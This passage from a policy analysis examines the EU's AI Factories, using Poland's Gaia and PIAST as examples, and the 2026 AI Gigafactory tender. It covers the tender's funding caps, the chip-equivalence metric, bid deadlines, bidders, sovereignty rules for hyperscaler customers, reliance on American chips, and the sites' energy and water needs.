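Cyfronet leaves it to the commercial clouds to serve customers who want to enter a credit card number and start at once. Marek Kasztelnik, Gaia's coordinator, compares the factory with venture capital, which is scarce in Poland. Gaia helps a startup early on but takes no stake in the company or its intellectual property. Once the product sells, the company is supposed to move to a commercial cloud or its own machines and free up the capacity for someone else.

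Much of what Cyfronet offers matches what the startups asked for. It already holds security certifications and keeps users' data separate. Its engineers are available by phone or in person, and it has curated satellite images that a space company could use for training. The two sides differ more on inference. Cyfronet already provides it to some clients, but the startups mostly saw the factory as a place to train and test prototypes.

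The main obstacle is EU competition law, which restricts subsidies that favour selected companies. Free computing time can count as such a subsidy. An exemption covers EuroHPC's half of the machine, so startups can use that half for free. Poland had not settled the rules for its half when Króliński and Lemke published their study in July 2026. Kasztelnik said the legal position depends on each country's regulations, so other host countries may have the same problem, but nobody in the study had checked.

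Cyfronet has also not yet put its assurances on security and ownership into a standard contract that a startup could read before applying. Króliński and Lemke recommend that factories publish minimum standards for response times, audits and intellectual property before they open to companies. This should cost little and would address several of the concerns in the table.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are among Polish startups, and Króliński and Lemke chose sectors where sensitive data makes a public provider unusually attractive. Neither factory was operating, so the startups were describing what they expected to need. Almost any startup would welcome free chips, but the programme's value depends on whether the free computing time leads to products that would not otherwise exist. Nobody can test that in Poland until the factories have had users for a while.

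### Who runs the factories, and where they are

PIAST and Gaia are both led by research institutions, which is typical. When Lemke and Schneider reviewed the first 13 factories in October 2025, they found only two without a university or research organisation among their partners. Only slightly more than half had a private-sector partner or one whose role was to support companies, and three offered contacts with funders. They concluded that the factories were well placed to help researchers but might struggle to attract companies, which work to shorter deadlines.

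They also doubted that the factories were as specialised as they claimed to be. Nine of the 13 covered at least five sectors, and only HammerHAI in Stuttgart focused exclusively on the strengths of local industry. A centre with a small staff will find it hard to offer expert help and well-prepared data in five fields at once, though a factory that specialises in one sector may find few customers there.

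Kyosovska and Renda, writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS, also criticised the factories' locations. They found that the sites overlap only loosely with Europe's leading centres of AI research and business, and asked in their subtitle whether they would become "cathedrals in the desert". Poland partly fits this pattern. Two-thirds of its AI startups are in Warsaw, Kraków and Wrocław, and Gaia is in one of those cities but PIAST is not.

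Location matters little to users who only need computing time, because they connect remotely and can apply for EuroHPC's share of a machine in another country. It matters more for the personal support that half the Polish interviewees valued. Króliński and Lemke argue that a factory in a weaker region can still be worthwhile if it builds skills and creates new demand. That is plausible, but it means judging the factory by the companies it helps to develop, which takes years, rather than by how much its chips are used.

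### Connecting the factories

A company that outgrows one factory cannot easily move to another, because the machines use different chips and software. Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Factories* that moving to a commercial cloud can also be difficult, because the supercomputers were not designed to work like one.

EuroHPC is trying to fix this with its Federation Platform, a common entry point to its supercomputers. It released the first version in April 2026, and the AI Factories are due to join later. Wood put the platform's budget at €20 million and described plans for a single login and cloud-style tools across all the machines.

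The other is the project on common standards and data services for which it invited proposals the same month. The budget is €25 million, of which the EU pays up to half. The winning consortium will also build a European service for open web data, according to EuroHPC JU. Spread evenly over 32 sites and three years, the budget comes to about €260,000 per site per year. That might pay for a few coordinators at each site, but not for much new software.

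The consortium must also define common indicators of the factories' impact, according to the call text published by Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU research funding. So a year after companies could first apply for computing time, EuroHPC still had no agreed way to measure that impact.

### The American and British schemes

The closest American counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It mainly serves university researchers and teachers, and at launch, startups needed a federal grant to qualify. Government agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft contribute the computing, so the amount a project can get depends on whose machines it uses.

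Britain's AI Research Resource is more like EuroHPC because the government pays for the machines and small companies can apply alongside academics. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of the same type as JUPITER's. The 15% of JUPITER that EuroHPC could give to companies would equal about two-thirds of Isambard-AI, but applicants across the EU would have to share it.

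## The AI Gigafactory tender: design, money and disputes

In February 2025 the Commission launched InvestAI, a programme meant to raise €20 billion for AI Gigafactories. It made the gigafactories a central part of its AI Continent Action Plan that April, and 76 groups then submitted expressions of interest. In December, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen put their total proposed investment at more than €230 billion, according to Awesome Capital's *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025). On the same day the Commission signed an agreement on the project with the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender. Regulation 2026/150 gave EuroHPC the power to support gigafactories in January 2026, and EuroHPC opened the tender for up to seven sites on 30 July.

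### Buying computing time in advance

The regulation allows EuroHPC to support a gigafactory either by paying for part of the computing equipment and owning that part, or by promising to buy computing time once the site is running. EuroHPC chose the second option.

Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), each winning consortium of companies, investors and public bodies gets a 6.5-year framework contract. The consortium has up to 18 months to open the site, followed by five years of public purchases. Payments start only after the site passes a technical audit, and EuroHPC JU told bidders in June that they could then claim payment every quarter.

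The consortium therefore has to raise all the construction money itself, so taxpayers don't pay for a site that never opens. In return, the consortium gets an anchor customer, a large buyer that commits in advance. This commitment makes the consortium's income predictable, so banks should be more willing to lend.

EuroHPC and the participating countries will buy managed services instead of bare chips. In the first contract, half the computing time at medium-sized sites and 60% at large ones is for platforms where users build and train their own models. The rest is for ready-made models and tools, aimed mainly at public administrations and small firms. The Council of the European Union made the EU's share free for public bodies and for innovation by small and growing companies.

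A very large training run needs thousands of chips at once. The consortium only has to provide such a block on a "best-efforts basis", so the contract does not guarantee that a European developer could train a frontier model when it wanted to.

### The money

The EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match its contribution. Computing equipment here includes chips, networks, cooling and software, but not buildings or running costs.

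| EU money | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Per site, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | |
| Per site, Phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | |
| All sites, Phase 1 | €0.4 billion | €0.6 billion | €1 billion |
| All sites, Phase 2 | €1.6 billion | €2.4 billion | €4 billion |
| Both phases | €2 billion | €3 billion | €5 billion |
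| With national matching | €4 billion | €6 billion | €10 billion |

The EU has secured only the €1 billion for Phase 1, as the digital-policy group Open Future pointed out in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 EU budget, which national governments and the European Parliament still have to agree on. The EU must also set up a successor to EuroHPC. Bidders must nevertheless submit a binding plan for Phase 2 and assume in their financial projections that the money will come.

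Phase 1 payments are small compared with the projects' expected cost. A Lot 2 site would receive €80 million a year for five years, half from the EU and half from participating countries, and a Lot 1 site would receive €40 million. EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion.

The 17% cap also makes the full grants hard to get. A Lot 2 consortium would need to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment to qualify for €1 billion from the EU, and a Lot 1 consortium about €2.9 billion to qualify for €500 million. If a Lot 2 site cost €5 billion in total, the EU could pay at most €850 million, even if all the money went on equipment.

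The Commission probably used the same arithmetic to reach the €30 billion it advertises for the whole programme, of which €10 billion is public money and at least €20 billion is from private investors. Seven full grants would require €29.4 billion of equipment. If the Commission did calculate it this way, the €30 billion excludes the buildings and several years of electricity.

Consortia can seek further help from the EIB and InvestAI. EuroHPC will consider any support they expect from either when it judges whether their financing is credible.

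### How big the sites have to be

EuroHPC kept the minimum sizes it had announced in June. A Lot 1 site must open with at least 25,000 H100 equivalents and grow to 75,000 in Phase 2. The minimums for Lot 2 are 40,000 and 100,000.

JUPITER has about 24,000 advanced chips. The regulation describes a gigafactory as having at least three to four times as many as the largest AI Factory, and only the Phase 2 minimums meet that standard. If the next EU budget doesn't fund the expansion, Europe could end up with four Lot 1 sites barely larger than JUPITER.

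The actual number of chips can be much lower, because newer chips count for more. EuroHPC counts one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips as 7.26 H100s, so about 10,300 Vera Rubin chips, less than half the number of chips in JUPITER, would meet the Phase 2 minimum for Lot 1.

EuroHPC's conversion to H100 equivalents overrates new chips for training. It averages a chip's speed at several levels of precision, adjusted for memory bandwidth, and gives 4-bit arithmetic 22.5% of the weight. The H100 cannot calculate in 4-bit, so it scores zero there. Developers use 4-bit mostly for inference, but it accounts for more than a quarter of the score of Nvidia's B200, based on the chip's published specifications. EuroHPC counts the B200 as 3.2 H100s, although the B200 is only about two and a half times as fast at 16-bit.

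By the method used above for JUPITER, 100,000 H100 equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Public buyers will get at most a third of the capacity. If they gave their whole share to one team for 90 days, the team could perform about 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of a leading laboratory's training runs.

Bidders have good reasons to exceed the minimums. A Lot 2 site could open with about 5,500 Vera Rubin chips. With that many chips, the consortium would have to spend more than €210,000 per chip, including networks and cooling, to qualify for the full €200 million in Phase 1. That is probably far above the market price. The consortium could instead reach the required spending by buying more chips, and EuroHPC gives extra points for this, up to 70,000 H100 equivalents at opening and 200,000 after expansion.

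### Delays

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to the headline of Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids means little by itself, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and consortia usually submit bids for large tenders at the last moment.

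On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money, but kept the Lot 2 deadline at 3 December. At the end of November, the news agency Europa Press reported, citing unnamed sources, that Lot 2 bidders now had until 30 December to prepare their proposals (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026)).

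The Lot 1 delay was foreseeable. The European AI Forum, which represents national AI associations, had warned about the tight funding timetable in a March letter (EAIF, 2026). A country that had not finished its 2026 budget could promise money provisionally, but it had to confirm the money six weeks before bids were due, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. Under the new timetable, the deadline for confirming it is 24 December.

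In June, EuroHPC expected to sign contracts roughly two months after the deadline. If it keeps to that schedule, the winning sites would have to open by about autumn 2028. Phase 2 could take another year after the new money becomes available, so most of the promised capacity is unlikely to exist before 2029.

### The bidders

Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Several groups have announced that they plan to bid:

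- **Spain** is competing in Lot 2. Its consortium consists of the national government, the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho.
- **A Nordic-Baltic group** brings together Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy-storage company Skeleton (Stan, 2026, in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).
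- **ÆTHER** plans to use chips from two European designers, SiPearl and Axelera, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026).
- **Polarise**, a cloud company in Düsseldorf, intends to join a consortium (Polarise, 2026).
- **České Radiokomunikace**, a Czech telecoms infrastructure company, wants to build a site in Czechia, according to Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026).

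The entry requirements are modest. A consortium's members need a combined average turnover of more than €200 million a year and must, between them, have built and run a data centre of at least 5 megawatts (MW) in the past three years. A full Lot 2 site should have a capacity of 150 MW, 30 times that minimum. EuroHPC will have to judge from the bids whether a consortium can handle a project of that size.

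### Will there be enough customers?

Policy researchers Hess and Sieker were already questioning demand for gigafactories in October 2025. Public buyers' payments can equal up to 34% of computing equipment costs, but the price of computing time also has to cover buildings, electricity, staff and interest. If those added 50% to the equipment cost over five years, public money would cover up to about 23% of the total, and other customers would have to pay the rest.

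Neither the €230 billion in expressions of interest nor the shortage of computing time on EuroHPC's existing machines is strong evidence for the supporters' case. The expressions of interest were non-binding and show only that companies would like to build gigafactories with public support. The shortage shows that startups and scientists want computing time that is mostly free. None of the five startups in the Polish study was building a large general-purpose model.

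Signed contracts with private customers would be much better evidence. Financial feasibility does make up 40% of EuroHPC's quality score, as much as the technical evaluation, and independent financial institutions will check each business plan. A bid fails if it scores below 60 out of 100 on financial feasibility. This should keep out the weakest plans, provided EuroHPC is willing to pick fewer than seven winners.

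The Commission has also broadened the purpose of the gigafactories. The regulation's preamble justifies their size by the need to train frontier models, but EuroHPC plans to devote 40–50% of its first purchases to ready-made services, mostly inference. This makes it easier to find customers, because far more organisations run AI models than train them.

It also weakens the case for such large sites. Training a frontier model requires many chips working closely together, but several smaller data centres can usually share inference for different customers. Commercial clouds already sell inference, so a gigafactory would have to charge less or offer something they don't, such as stronger protection from foreign laws.

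### American cloud companies as customers

The easiest way to fill a gigafactory would be to rent much of it to a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. EuroHPC allows this and says in its tender documents that such companies could help make a site viable in its early years.

In its March letter, the EAIF argued that giving hyperscalers publicly funded capacity would contradict the aim of reducing their dominance. It wanted EuroHPC to reserve capacity for European users, with exceptions only where they served Europe's strategic interests. In September, Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) described the scheme as using public money to guarantee demand, and argued that relying on it to strengthen Europe's technological independence carries a risk.

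EuroHPC's answer is a set of rules on control:

- A company or public body under EU control must lead each consortium.
- Staff in the EU must run the core systems, and the consortium must keep the site's operational data there.
- The consortium cannot subcontract core technical work to companies outside the EU.
- The site must screen all of its users, including a hyperscaler's customers.
- A public board must approve agreements with foreign users that might threaten EU interests.

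These rules protect the facility and the computing time that public bodies buy. They give much less protection to the customers of a hyperscaler that rents part of the site, because EuroHPC exempts such anchor customers' services from the rules on sovereignty and data location. American law can require US companies to hand over data they store abroad, so a European hospital that bought an American company's cloud service inside a gigafactory could face much the same legal risks as in that company's own data centre.

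The EAIF's objection is only partly right about the money. Public bodies pay for their own share of the computing time, and a hyperscaler would pay for whatever it used, but the public contract would still help finance a building the hyperscaler needed. EuroHPC could avoid this by limiting how much of a site one foreign customer may rent, although a strict limit would make the site harder to fill. Instead, it asks bidders for a plan to widen their customer base over time. How well this works will depend on how firmly EuroHPC enforces those plans.

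### American chips

The chips will be mostly American, as Stan noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders get hardware, and presents the letters as part of the EU's trade deal with the United States, according to El Derecho.

The letters may shorten the wait for chips, but EuroHPC JU told bidders in its June briefing that sites using American chips would still have to comply with any US restrictions on how those chips are used. The US government could therefore influence who uses a European gigafactory even if no American company had a stake in it.

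EuroHPC only encourages bidders to use European chips. It expects more on software, where each site should run on a European-controlled cloud and AI system within four years of opening. By then, only one of the five years of Phase 1 purchases would remain. Europe's contribution to the digital supply chain and its independence are part of a criterion worth 12% of the quality score. A bid like ÆTHER's would therefore gain some points from using European chips, but it could easily lose more on the technical evaluation if those chips were slower.

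Buying American chips is still reasonable if the alternative is to build no gigafactories. Europe would at least own the buildings, train the staff and control access to much of the computing power.

### Energy, water and location

EuroHPC expects a full-size Lot 1 site to have at least 120 MW of electrical capacity for its computing equipment, and a Lot 2 site at least 150 MW. Seven sites at those minimums would need 930 MW. At full power all year, they would use about 8 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.3% of the EU's electricity consumption. Europe could manage this load, but a single site could strain its local grid, since one Lot 2 site would use as much electricity as about 350,000 households.

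These power minimums look high for the number of chips. EuroHPC estimates that a Lot 1 site would need 15–30 MW for its first 25,000 H100 equivalents. At the same rate, 75,000 H100 equivalents would need 45–90 MW, well below 120 MW. Bidders can argue for a lower figure, but EuroHPC seems to expect sites to grow beyond the minimum size.

A new grid connection of this size can take years in parts of Europe, so the 18-month limit favours bidders that already have land, permits and power. The Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to make data centres easier to build, but it is unlikely to make much difference to sites that have to open in 2028.

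Environmental performance has little effect on which bids win. Clean energy, energy efficiency, emissions and water use together make up 4% of the quality score, and a bid needs only half of those points to pass. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water. Closed cooling systems use much less but can need more electricity, especially in hot weather, so a site in Spain will probably face a harder choice between saving water and saving electricity than one in Finland.

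National budgets may influence where gigafactories are built more than climate or electricity prices do. Each country chooses which lot to support, and its pledge is tied to a site in a particular country. A place with cheap, clean power is of little use to a bidder if no government has pledged money for a site there. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the sites are also expected to cover at least seven member states. Spreading them out should help governments agree on funding, but could mean passing over a second good site in a country that already has one.
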